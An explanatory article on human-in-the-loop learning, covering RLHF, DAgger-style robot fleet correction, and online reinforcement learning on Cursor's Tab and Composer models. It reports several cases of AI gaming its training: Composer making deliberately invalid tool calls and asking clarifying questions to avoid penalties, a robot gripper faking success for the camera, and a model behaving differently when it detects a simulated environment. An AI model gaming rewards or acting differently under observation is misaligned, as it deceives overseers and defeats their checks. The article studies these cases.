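# Cloud-based human-in-the-loop learning: how people steer AI systems that learn from them, and what this assumes about human feedback

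## What these systems are and what they take for granted

In cloud-based human-in-the-loop learning, a central server collects people's reactions to an AI system and uses them to update the system for everyone. This happens during ordinary use, so the people who rely on the system also supply the feedback it learns from. Some coding assistants, chatbots and robot fleets work this way.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a function that crashes on empty input. The assistant edits her file. She keeps half of the edit, deletes the rest and types a complaint about a case that now breaks. Her editor records all this and sends it to the company that makes the assistant, whose server also holds records from thousands of other programmers. Software on the server turns the records into scores and adjusts the assistant's model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company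 tests the new version and, by the next morning, has released it to every customer, including people who never ran into her bug.

Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, runs almost exactly this loop for its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company's own account. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns these into scores, uses the scores to update all the model's weights, and runs its test suites on the result. If nothing important has got worse, the new version goes live. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can work with several versions in one day.

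"Cloud-based human-in-the-loop learning" is a description, not the name of a single product or method. Engineers also use "human in the loop" for flight simulators with a live pilot and for weapons that fire only on a person's order. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) catalogues ten recurring designs, two of which together cover most of what the full phrase describes. In "Thumbs Up or Down", users correct the model's output while they work with it, and in "Continuous Learning", developers regularly retrain the model on examples that arise in use.

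Human-in-the-loop learning is training in which a system repeatedly receives human input about its behaviour and changes in response. The central learner is the server that pools this input from many users or machines, updates one shared model and sends the updated model back to them. If a doctor must approve every suggestion a hospital program makes, the program has a human in the loop. But if those approvals never change the program, it is not doing human-in-the-loop learning.

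### Teaching the system and directing it

People take part in this loop in two ways. Some supply the behaviour and judgements the system learns from, while others direct it by deciding which reactions count, what score each one earns and which version is released. At Cursor, different people do these two jobs, although the phrase "human in the loop" suggests one person who does both. Programmers react to the model's edits, and the company's staff write the scoring rule and fix it when it goes wrong. A programmer who deletes half an edit has full control of her own file, but Cursor decides how that deletion affects the model.

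Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, sort systems by who makes the decision. They call a video service that picks what to show, and takes corrections as one input among others, "human-in-the-loop" because the AI decides. They call a program that flags a patient's diabetes when a physician prescribes steroids "AI-in-the-loop" because the physician decides. The coding assistant doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the programmer decides about each edit, but those decisions also feed a training process she has no say in.

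Paid raters may not direct much either. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about edge cases. Customers who typed requests into OpenAI's trial interface largely determined what the contractors judged. The paper lists all three groups as influences on the result and does not claim that any of them is the right source of preferences.

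### From reactions to training

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action or answer. In current systems, the policy is usually a large neural network. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by letting the system act, giving it a numerical reward, and making well-rewarded actions more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a formula for a good explanation or a properly cleaned table, so for such tasks the reward has to come from people, who are far too slow to score the thousands of hours of trial that training can take. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that learns from a modest number of human judgements to predict how people would judge an output. The policy is then trained using these predictions as the reward. This combination is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

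Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as a rating, a ranking, a thumbs-up or a written correction. Implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour that the operator reads as a judgement. Cursor, for example, reports measuring whether an edit persists in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In an intervention, a person takes over during the task, as a remote operator does when a robot gets stuck, and the recorded actions become training data. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, distinguish instructive feedback, which specifies what to do, from evaluative feedback, which only grades what the system did. An intervention shows the right action, whereas after a thumbs-down the central learner has to infer which of several hundred words prompted it.

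It also matters which version of the model people were reacting to. Data are on-policy when they come from the same version that is being trained. Feedback on last month's version covers mistakes that the model may no longer make, and none of its new ones. Jackson and colleagues consider the five-hour cycle important because it keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, whereas stale data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

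That risk overlaps with reward hacking, which is gaining a high training score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. Composer works by calling tools, such as commands that read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Because discarded examples could not earn a bad score, the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make such tricks harder to sustain than a simulated test does, because people with work to finish are less forgiving. They add that a higher score means a better model by definition if the reward truly captures what users want, but their argument depends entirely on that condition.

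### Where the method came from

The parts of the loop are older than the services that now combine them. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had each trainer watch one program play Tetris and send it positive or negative signals. The program fitted a simple model of the trainer's rewards and then always made the move with the highest predicted reward. In this experiment, human teaching made learning faster but did not lead to better play in the long run. By its third game, the program cleared about 66 lines on average, while most of the self-taught programs in the comparison were still playing at random. After thousands of games, the best of those self-taught programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

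*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) addresses a weakness of teaching by demonstration. A program that merely copies an expert learns only from situations the expert gets into. Its first mistake may put it in a situation the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another. If the program errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that is up to 25 mistakes, compared with an average of half a mistake if one mistake did not make others more likely.

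The DAgger algorithm lets the learner act and asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reaches. It adds the answers to all the earlier data, retrains the learner, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the number of steps in the task. In one test, a human expert used DAgger to teach a program to steer a car in a racing game. The lesson for later human-in-the-loop systems is that people should respond to what the system itself does, including its mistakes.

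Rewarding a network directly takes too much human time when it needs thousands of hours of practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead trained the policy with a reward model that learned from people's choices. Contractors watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The reward model trained on these choices while the policy trained on the reward model. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Another 900, which took the researchers less than an hour, taught one robot to do backflips.

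The comparisons had to continue throughout training. In a test where simulated raters gave them only at the start, the policy for the tennis game Pong sometimes avoided losing points without scoring, so the rallies never ended.

InstructGPT applied the same method to general requests in language. Contractors wrote sample answers for a first round of training, then ranked the model's own outputs. The rankings were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the policy. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues note that the ranking and training can repeat continuously on the newest policy, though most of their own rankings were of outputs from earlier versions trained only on the sample answers.

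### What a central server adds

Composer's five-hour cycle makes that repetition routine. Its central server also pools feedback, which matters because one programmer's deleted line is weak evidence about the model. Jackson and colleagues report that even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that progress requires large batches. The server also allows people to supervise remotely. The Tetris trainer watched the game she was judging, but a robot's operator may be in another city, and InstructGPT's contractors could not see the setting in which anyone would read the answers they ranked.

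A Tetris trainer who rewarded a bad move spoiled only one player. In a shared model, a wrong lesson that gets past the release tests reaches every user with the next version, and the tests catch only what somebody thought to measure. A repair reaches everyone just as quickly. Users who share a model must also compromise when they want different things from it. Ouyang and colleagues say that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggest models that particular groups could adapt. Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

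### Five assumptions about the people

These systems work only if the feedback is reliable enough to justify the weight that training gives it. This requires five conditions, the reliability assumptions: the people giving feedback are informed, sincere, free of shared bias and unaffected by the system, and the system interprets them correctly. Lindner and El-Assady find that most existing methods treat people as noisy but unbiased and unchanging, which they call plainly wrong. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much harm this treatment causes.

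People can give informed feedback only if they can see the result and judge it. OpenAI's 2017 post on learning from human preferences describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it appeared on screen to have succeeded. Even a careful and honest rater would have approved it, and the researchers had to add visual cues to the scene before people could tell the difference.

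Sincerity means that the signal expresses what the person thinks. A user may click thumbs-up just to close a pop-up, and a prankster may praise bad output on purpose. Natarajan and colleagues treat incorrect advice from adversaries as a common danger of human-in-the-loop systems, and conclude that these systems must model how credible each person is. Credibility is easier to model for a hired rater who has passed a screening test, as InstructGPT's contractors had, than for an unknown user.

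Honest mistakes do little harm as long as people make them independently. Christiano and colleagues built a version of this assumption into their reward model, which allows a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. If a thousand raters each get one comparison in ten wrong for unrelated reasons, the majority is almost certainly right. But if all thousand prefer the longer answer because it looks more thorough, adding raters only strengthens the model's mistaken preference for longer answers.

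InstructGPT sometimes hedged over simple questions that had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because contractors were instructed to reward epistemic humility, which is openness about what one does not know. They also report that contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Having several people rate the same answer can reveal such disagreement, but it can't reveal a habit they all share, because that looks like consensus.

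Training also tends to treat a person's standards as fixed while the system changes. Knox and Stone had already recognized that trainers expect more as the learner improves, so a Tetris move that earns praise in the first game may earn none in the third. They called for learning methods that give recent feedback more weight. Rising standards are benign, but if people come to accept whatever the system habitually gives them, their feedback measures the system's influence on them as well as its quality.

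Even perfect feedback is useless if it is interpreted wrongly. A programmer may keep an edit because she approves of it or because she has not looked at it yet. Knox and Stone treated a trainer's silence as no feedback, but another designer might have treated it as consent. Cursor had a subtler problem with the reward for Composer, which depended partly on the edits the model made. A clarifying question contains no code, so it could not be penalised for bad code. Training therefore favoured questions over risky edits, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without a change to the reward. The scoring rule was at fault, whatever users wanted, and Cursor's staff rewrote it after finding the problem through their own monitoring.

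## Learning from remote operators who correct robots

When a warehouse arm misses the same box twice and a remote operator takes over, the recording shows the movements that finally lifted the box. The central learner can then train the policy to repeat them. This works only if the company running the robots can trust the operator to be good at the task, step in soon enough, and make corrections that are compatible with those of her colleagues.

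### Why copying is not enough

The simplest way for a robot to learn from an operator is to copy recordings of her doing the whole task, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. With this method, one mistake by the robot leads to others, a problem that DAgger was designed to fix.

Ross and colleagues state the T²ε bound for costs as well as for counts of mistakes. Each of the task's T steps has a cost between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst possible), and ε is the average probability that the copy chooses differently from the expert in situations the expert encounters. The copy's expected total cost is then at most the expert's own cost plus T²ε. T is squared because the copy can slip at any of the T steps, and in the worst case a slip ruins all the remaining steps, of which there may be nearly T. The damage does grow this fast for some tasks, so a better proof would not remove the square.

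For DAgger, ε is the average probability that the learner and the expert disagree in the situations that the learner itself reaches. The learner's extra cost can be bounded by starting with the learner performing the whole task, then having the expert take over for the last step, then for the last two, and so on until she does everything. Each change hands one more decision from the learner to the expert. A disagreement on that decision adds at most u to the total cost, where u is the most harm that one wrong action can do if the expert handles everything after it. Over T such changes, the extra cost is at most uTε. DAgger needs on the order of uT rounds of training to find a policy this good, and its full guarantee also includes a constant that does not grow with T.

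In a task of 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, plain copying can have a total cost up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 higher than the expert's. For DAgger, the limit is 0.1u plus the constant. If the expert could recover from any slip at a cost of 3, then u is 3 and the first term is 0.3. If a single slip can wreck the whole task, u may be as large as 100, which brings the term back to 10 and removes the advantage. Correction therefore helps most where mistakes are reversible, as when a robot drops a box it can pick up again rather than a glass that breaks.

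Both bounds are relative to the expert's own performance. If the operator creases one shirt in ten, a policy that matches her exactly will also crease one in ten, and the guarantee will still hold. The theory assumes that the operator is competent, but the algorithm doesn't check whether she is.

### Letting the operator decide when to take over

DAgger is also awkward for a human expert. In its simplest form, a driver has to keep supplying steering angles for a car that she is not steering. In another form, the car follows either her command or the learner's at each step, chosen at random with weighted odds. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that both arrangements make her commands less reliable. People steer by feeling how the car responds. A driver whose commands take effect only some of the time feels something like a delay in the steering, and over time she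 changes how she drives.

The "human-gated" version lets the human driver decide when to take over. The learner drives until she sees it heading for trouble. She then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety without interference, and returns control. Only her actions during these recoveries go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road where a car had to weave between parked cars. Each method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 recorded actions, and then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated learner's collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily than those of the other methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the coin toss gave the learner control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay caused this, but they did not test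 it separately. They also report that the human-gated learner drove better in a real car, with simulated parked cars. In the final round it collected fewer than 2,000 actions because the driver no longer had enough reason to intervene.

Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a threshold of uncertainty above which the finished policy is likely to drive badly. The policy consisted of several networks, and they measured its uncertainty by the spread of the networks' outputs. They logged this uncertainty at every takeover and averaged the last quarter of the log, so the threshold depends on when the driver chose to take over.

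All of this requires the person to take over in time. Kelly and colleagues call the method unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it. Late takeovers also affect the data. If a driver always waits until the wheels touch the verge, the car gets examples of how to leave the verge but none of how to stay away from it. HG-DAgger at least does not train on the stretches in which the driver did nothing, whereas a system that did would be treating her inattention as approval.

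The driver may also have information that the car lacks. Kelly and colleagues model this mathematically by giving the expert the full state of the world and the policy only its sensor readings. If the driver brakes because a pedestrian is looking at his phone, and the sensors do not detect phones, the policy cannot learn the correction properly.

### Few people, many robots

Companies that run large robot fleets cannot afford an operator for each robot, and one person cannot follow dozens of screens closely for hours. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists Amazon, Waymo and Zoox among the companies that use remote operators to help robots that get stuck. When a few operators share a large fleet, software has to decide which robots get help.

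Fleet-DAgger assigns operators to robots using a priority score. At every time step, the software scores each robot based on its situation and the current policy. An operator who starts helping a robot stays for a minimum period, which prevents constant switching, and stays longer if the robot still ranks high. Free operators go to the highest-ranked robots that have no helper. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if operators are idle. Every action an operator takes while controlling a robot goes into a common data set, which the central learner uses to retrain the policy that all the robots share.

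Different scores give different versions of the method. Hoque and colleagues propose a version that puts stranded robots first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots at high risk of getting stranded. For an initial period, however, it leaves stranded robots where they are, because they would soon get stranded again under a poor policy and an operator teaches the fleet more by driving a robot that still works.

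To compare versions, Hoque and colleagues define the return on human effort. For N robots and M people it is the expected value of

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

The reward is summed over all robots and all time steps. Each person helping at a given step adds one unit of human time, and the 1 in the denominator only prevents division by zero. Suppose 10 people look after 100 robots, which complete 2,000 tasks at one point of reward each while using 399 units of human time. The return is 0.1 × 2,000 / 400 = 0.5. If a better policy lets the fleet do the same work with 199 units, the return doubles to 1. The measure does not account for how tiring each minute was, and an accident lowers it only through the lost work and the human time spent on the reset.

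Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and 10 supervisors for 10,000 time steps on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and manipulating a cube with a robotic hand. On all three, their version completed the task most often and had the highest return on human effort, up to 8.8 times higher than the alternatives. It also needed more resets than the alternatives on the cube task. However, the supervisors were programs that had already mastered the tasks, so the simulations tested how help was allocated and left out most of what makes human help unreliable.

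In a smaller test with human supervisors, two people remotely supervised four real robot arms, each of which had to push a small cube to a target. The supervisors chose pushes on a keyboard over the internet, and when a cube hit the edge, someone had to move it back by hand. The same version again performed best, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest the margin was small because failures were harder to predict from camera images and the uncertainty score worked less well with human supervisors than with programs. A person may push the cube left and then up, or up and then left. A policy trained on both is uncertain about the next push, so the software sends help to the robot even though either push would work.

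The formal model assumes that every supervisor acts in the same way, always knows what is happening around the robot, and moves from one robot to the next without delay. Hoque and colleagues list these assumptions as limitations.

### Operators who do the job differently

Disagreement between operators is dangerous when a policy averages their actions. If one operator steers left around a pillar and another steers right, a policy that outputs a single best guess may head for the pillar. In *IIFL*, Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) reproduced this averaging problem in a small simulated maze, where half of the demonstrations went above an obstacle and half went below. The ordinary copying policy averaged the two directions, which cancelled out, so it stopped at the fork in all 100 trials.

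IIFL (Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning) replaces the single guess with an energy function, a network that takes a situation and a possible action and returns a number, which is low when the action fits what the operators did. Going left and going right can both have low energy while going straight ahead has high energy. The robot searches for an action with low energy. An energy-based version trained only on the recorded demonstrations got past the fork, but it failed every trial when simulated wind pushed it off course in the corridor beyond. After interactive training, IIFL succeeded in all 100 trials.

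The software also needs a new way to decide which robot should get help. Fleet-DAgger measures uncertainty by how much the answers of several networks differ, but networks that have learned two good routes will differ even though either route would work. Datta and colleagues train two energy functions on different samples of the data and compare all the actions that each one favours. If both functions give low energy to going left and to going right, they agree, even if each would pick a different route. In a situation unlike any that the operators handled, the two functions tend to favour different actions, and the robot moves up the queue for help.

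They then repeated the test with four arms and two human supervisors, placing an obstacle in the middle of each workspace. When both routes around the obstacle were equally long, one supervisor always pushed the cube clockwise and the other counterclockwise. IIFL averaged 36.3 successful pushes to the target per trial, compared with 7.0 for Fleet-DAgger with an ordinary policy and 20.3 for an energy-based policy without interactive training. Its return on human effort was 0.71, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary policy. The two energy-based methods needed about the same number of resets, so the arms had not yet learned from the corrections to avoid collisions. Datta and colleagues think the trials were too short for the arms to learn this.

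These supervisors disagreed about the route, but both routes were good. The method still assumes that every operator performs at or near the best possible level. The central learner cannot tell an alternative technique from a bad habit, so an operator who regularly scraped the obstacle would add another low-energy action. Choosing an action also took 82 times as much computation as with an ordinary policy.

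### A loop that closes within minutes

Hoque and Datta's robots pushed cubes around small tables. By January 2026, researchers had combined the same ideas with large general-purpose models and a cloud server. *SOP* (2026) describes Scalable Online Post-training, a system for improving vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The base model had been trained on about 160 hours of recorded robot data before online post-training began.

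Each robot runs the latest policy, and a person can take over when it is failing or about to fail. When the attempt ends, the robot uploads the whole recording, including any intervention. A learner in the cloud continually updates the model on batches drawn from these recordings. Every 25 training steps, it sends out new weights, which typically reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. The robots switch to the new weights between attempts, so no recording mixes two versions of the policy.

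The learner has to balance fresh recordings against the older demonstrations, because training only on fresh data could erase skills that the robots have not used that day. SOP first gives every task an equal share of the training. Within each task, it sets the share of fresh data to

exp(α × L_on) / (exp(α × L_on) + exp(L_off))

L_on is the model's average training loss on the fresh data over the last 200 steps, and L_off is the same average for the old demonstrations. A higher loss means the model fits the data worse. The factor α is greater than 1, which raises the share of fresh data in the batch. The system keeps that share between 20% and 80%, whatever the formula gives. With α at 1.5 and both losses at 0.4, fresh data would make up 55% of the batch. If the loss on fresh data rose to 1.0 because the robots had started to encounter unfamiliar packaging, the share would rise to 75%.

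The rule directs training to whatever the model fits worst. This makes sense when the operator is handling a new situation well, but less sense when she is clumsy, because erratic corrections are also hard to fit and raise the loss. Like DAgger, SOP assumes a competent operator, and under this rule an operator's worst corrections could get extra weight.

In the main experiment, ten two-armed robots shared one model. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. After three hours, SOP with HG-DAgger reached success rates of 94%, 96% and 98% across the three kinds of task, well above the same method without the continuous loop. The robots also made roughly twice as many attempts per hour. This rate includes failed attempts and excludes the time people spent resetting the scene. About 70% of the grocery items in the test also appeared in a typical training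 session, so the result is stronger evidence of reliability on familiar stock than on new products.

Corrections improved the model more than further demonstrations did. For a base model trained on half the original data, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. DAgger's advantage over plain copying thus also held for a much larger model.

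The *SOP* researchers tested the effect of fleet size on the grocery task alone, with one, two and four robots.

| Robots | Success after 180 minutes | Minutes to reach 80% success | Total robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 287 |

Four robots reached the target 2.4 times as fast as one but used about 65% more robot time in total, so the researchers' description of this as near-linear scaling is generous. The speedup is still useful if the robots are at work anyway. The researchers say it was an open question whether it would continue in much larger fleets.

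They also report that the robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse. This would be the best evidence that the system is ready for real work, but the claim appears only in one sentence of the introduction, with no count of attempts, failures or interventions.

### Adding the outcome to the correction

Every method described so far treats the operator's action as correct. *π∗0.6* (November 2025) introduced RECAP, which also rewards the learner based on how the task turned out. RECAP trains on demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts.

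A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the current situation how well the task will go. Comparing this prediction with what happened next gives an estimate of each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. RECAP gives each action a yes-or-no label depending on whether this estimate exceeds a threshold. The policy receives the label as an extra input during training, so it can learn from both good and poor actions while distinguishing between them. When the robot is in use, the software sets the label to "yes" so that the policy produces the better actions. An earlier method set the threshold at zero and amplified the label's effect at run time instead. *π∗0.6* warns that strong amplification can make the robot's movements extreme and aggressive, and reports that adjusting the threshold gave good results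 more easily.

Both DAgger bounds tie the robot's performance to the expert's, and learning from outcomes loosens that tie. If the robot finds a quicker way to fold a sleeve, the reward can favour it even though no operator demonstrated it. Learning then depends less on the operator's skill and more on the value function, since an error in predicting success will mislabel an action.

Some of the evidence on RECAP comes from teams that built their own versions for comparison. *SOP* reports that RECAP, run inside its system, improved on the base model but did less well than operator corrections. The gap was widest in grocery restocking, where the value function has to predict well across a very large range of objects. In another team's phone-packing test, the score fell from 79.2% to 75.0% after one round of RECAP, which is designed to be repeated. Neither comparison settles how well RECAP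 works when its inventors run it.

### Ninety-six robots and no further corrections

The phone-packing test appears in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026). The paper's method, Collective Experience Learning, begins in the usual way, with human demonstrations followed by HG-DAgger on many robots at once. In the later stages of training, operators no longer correct the robots. People only mark each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watch for safety problems.

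The robots learn by imitating only their own successful movements, and their failures determine which of these they practise more often. When a robot fumbles the charging cable while packing a phone box, for example, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the failure. It searches the whole fleet's successful recordings for similar stretches, allowing for differences in speed, and typically keeps the ten closest. It extends each by about a second on either side and makes these movements more likely to appear in the next training batches. This boost fades with time unless similar failures keep occurring.

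The team tested five tasks, giving each policy 120 attempts on two robots that had contributed no training data. Demonstrations alone produced an average success rate of 36.3%. Corrections raised it to 81.0%, and the fleet's own experience raised it to 97.3%. On phone packaging, where a robot must place five items in a box and close it, training with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. The improvement was smaller in flower arranging, where failures fell from two in 120 attempts to one.

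Six people also did the tasks by remote control, each making 20 attempts per task. They succeeded about 81% of the time on average, and about 75% of the time on phone packaging. Their average almost equals that of the policy trained on corrections, as one would expect if policies that imitate people tend not to surpass them. The results differ more on individual tasks, and the six may not have been the people who supplied the corrections. Even so, "expert" overstates the skill of a teacher who fails at phone packaging about a quarter of the time. Controlling two robot arms through cameras is difficult, and a person who packs phones perfectly by hand may be a mediocre operator.

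Corrections also stopped improving results as fleets grew. With HG-DAgger, success levelled off on phone charging and phone packaging and declined on stool assembly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that operators could no longer watch and correct so many robots properly, though it acknowledges that the data changed as well. Training on a single robot sometimes left the policy worse than before the corrections began, perhaps because it had overfitted to one workstation and one operator's habits.

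Learning from the fleet's own attempts also requires a minimum number of robots. With eight robots, it made the policy worse than its starting point on both stool assembly and phone packaging, possibly because there were too few relevant successes to learn from. With 16 robots, phone packaging reached 86.7%. It reached 64.2% when the researchers switched off the search for relevant successes and sampled all successes equally, so simply imitating past successes did harm. Each robot ran for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiments do not separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity.

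Keeping 96 robots running was also an engineering problem. During one run of almost eight hours, with an hour's break for the operators' lunch, one of the robots developed a fault every 22 minutes on average. The system restarted the affected robot's software while the others carried on, and the robots lost only 1.3% of their total time to faults. Because the cloud computed the robots' movements as well as training the policy, the system also had to discard any movement computed for a robot before it restarted. Otherwise the robot might have made a movement meant for an earlier scene, and the learner would have recorded the mismatch as experience.

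People still have to judge every phone-packaging attempt and reset the workstation. Each robot finishes an attempt about every four minutes, so a fleet of 96 produces about 24 a minute. Judging and resetting take less skill than steering a robot arm, but the amount of work grows with the fleet.

Training now depends heavily on the success label. If a tired operator makes a false acceptance, such as passing a box with the cable trapped under the lid, the central learner trains on a failed attempt as if it were a success. The search for relevant successes could make this worse. It looks for recordings labeled as successes that resemble failures, and a mislabeled failure will resemble other failures more closely than most real successes do. The learner would then train more on the bad movement, and the next version of the policy, which generates the next round of data, would be more likely to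 repeat it.

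## Learning from the users and raters of online assistants

Unlike an operator who takes over a stuck robot, most people who use a chatbot or a coding assistant don't mean to teach it. They are only trying to get something done, so the company has to guess from their behaviour what they thought of the result, or pay raters to judge it. Meta does both for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026).

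Suppose a user tells a pirate character that she has failed her driving test, and the pirate answers with a joke. Meta's software filters logged conversations like this one for privacy and safety, drops those that closely resemble others, and sends a sample to paid annotators. An annotator sees the character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and picks the more engaging reply. Meta uses these choices to train a preference model, a type of reward model, whose scores then guide the chat model's training.

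The other route needs no annotator, because it uses signals from users. The log records whether a user sends another message within ten minutes and whether she taps a thumbs-up. For each signal, Meta trains a classifier, a network that estimates how likely a given reply is to get that signal. Those estimates can also serve as scores for the reply.

If a user says she failed a test and the assistant replies with a joke, an annotator can follow instructions and compare the reply with a second one, but she isn't the person who failed and can't tell whether the joke helped. The user knows whether it helped, but her next message may have nothing to do with the joke.

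### Turning a keystroke into a reward

With enough users, a company can skip the reward model and score the model's behaviour directly. Cursor did this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change as she types and suggests it to her. She accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

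In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance that the user accepts the suggestion, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the best policy is to show no suggestion below the threshold. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and jumps to other places in the code.

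To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

gradient of average reward = average of [gradient of log π(a | s) × R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability the model assigns to a in state s, and R is the reward. Changing the model's weights in the direction of the gradient of log π makes the action more likely. Training therefore makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

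The formula explains why Cursor wants on-policy data. The average on the right must be taken over actions drawn from the model being updated, so after a single update the old data no longer qualifies. To get fresh data, Cursor has to release the new version and observe what users do with it. In September 2025, releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours.

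Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer that they did not want.

A system that learns from programmers' responses to its suggestions also needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes the rule used in an open-source system modelled on Cursor's. The system's plug-in reports a rejection if the user makes other edits or does not press Tab within ten seconds. It therefore records a rejection even if the programmer is still reading a long suggestion when the ten seconds run out.

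### Composer's live training

Composer carries out whole requests, and most of its training happens in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues say that it is fairly easy to simulate a programmer's computer but hard to simulate the programmer, and that a model built to imitate users would introduce errors. Live training avoids these errors by learning from real users. Most users react within an hour of an edit, which makes the five-hour cycle possible.

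Before each release, Cursor runs tests that include its own benchmark, CursorBench. It also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time and compares the results. By the company's figures, live training of Composer 1.5 increased the persistence of edits in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error for these figures. Response times also fell by 10.3%, so some users may have complained less because they waited less.

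The first of Composer's two reward hacks, the deliberately broken tool calls, can be explained with arithmetic much like Tab's. Suppose a task done well earns a reward of 1 and a task done badly earns −1. If Composer succeeds at a task 20% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. When Cursor was still discarding every example with an invalid tool call, such a call in effect earned 0, which is better than −0.6. Broken calls could spread without being rewarded, because training made the model's other actions on hard tasks less likely, and the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so broken calls gained some of the probability the others lost. Once Cursor counted an invalid call as a failure, it earned −1, and an honest attempt was better whenever its chance of success was above zero.

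Cursor deliberately gave Tab a reward of zero for showing nothing, because a model that is probably wrong should not make a suggestion. Showing nothing is less appropriate in Composer, where the user has asked for something and is waiting for it.

The second hack was to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. It was harder to correct because Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues do not say which change to the reward stabilised the rate of editing.

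They see each attempted hack as a bug report, since real users object to cheating, whereas in a simulation it would simply raise the score. This holds only "if our reward truly captures what users want", and both hacks arose because the reward did not.

People who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor discarded those examples, so their annoyance could not affect training. A clarifying question can look reasonable to the person who gets it, and the problem shows up only in the rate of editing across many sessions, which Cursor's staff were monitoring. The A/B measures might even have improved, since users should keep a larger share of a model's edits when it avoids risky ones.

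Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as much synthetic data as its predecessor. The company warned that this made reward hacking more likely, and said it had used automated monitoring tools to find and diagnose the problems.

Live training helps more clearly against tricks that work only because the environment is simulated. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect a fake environment and behaves differently there than in production. That difference disappears when the training data come from users' own projects.

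Feedback will change as assistants take on longer jobs. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names tasks that would take a person hours as a focus for future versions. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return to such tasks only every few hours and to give less frequent but clearer feedback, because they will be judging a finished result. However, a single judgment on hours of work does little to help the central learner find the step that went wrong.

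### Hearts and farewells

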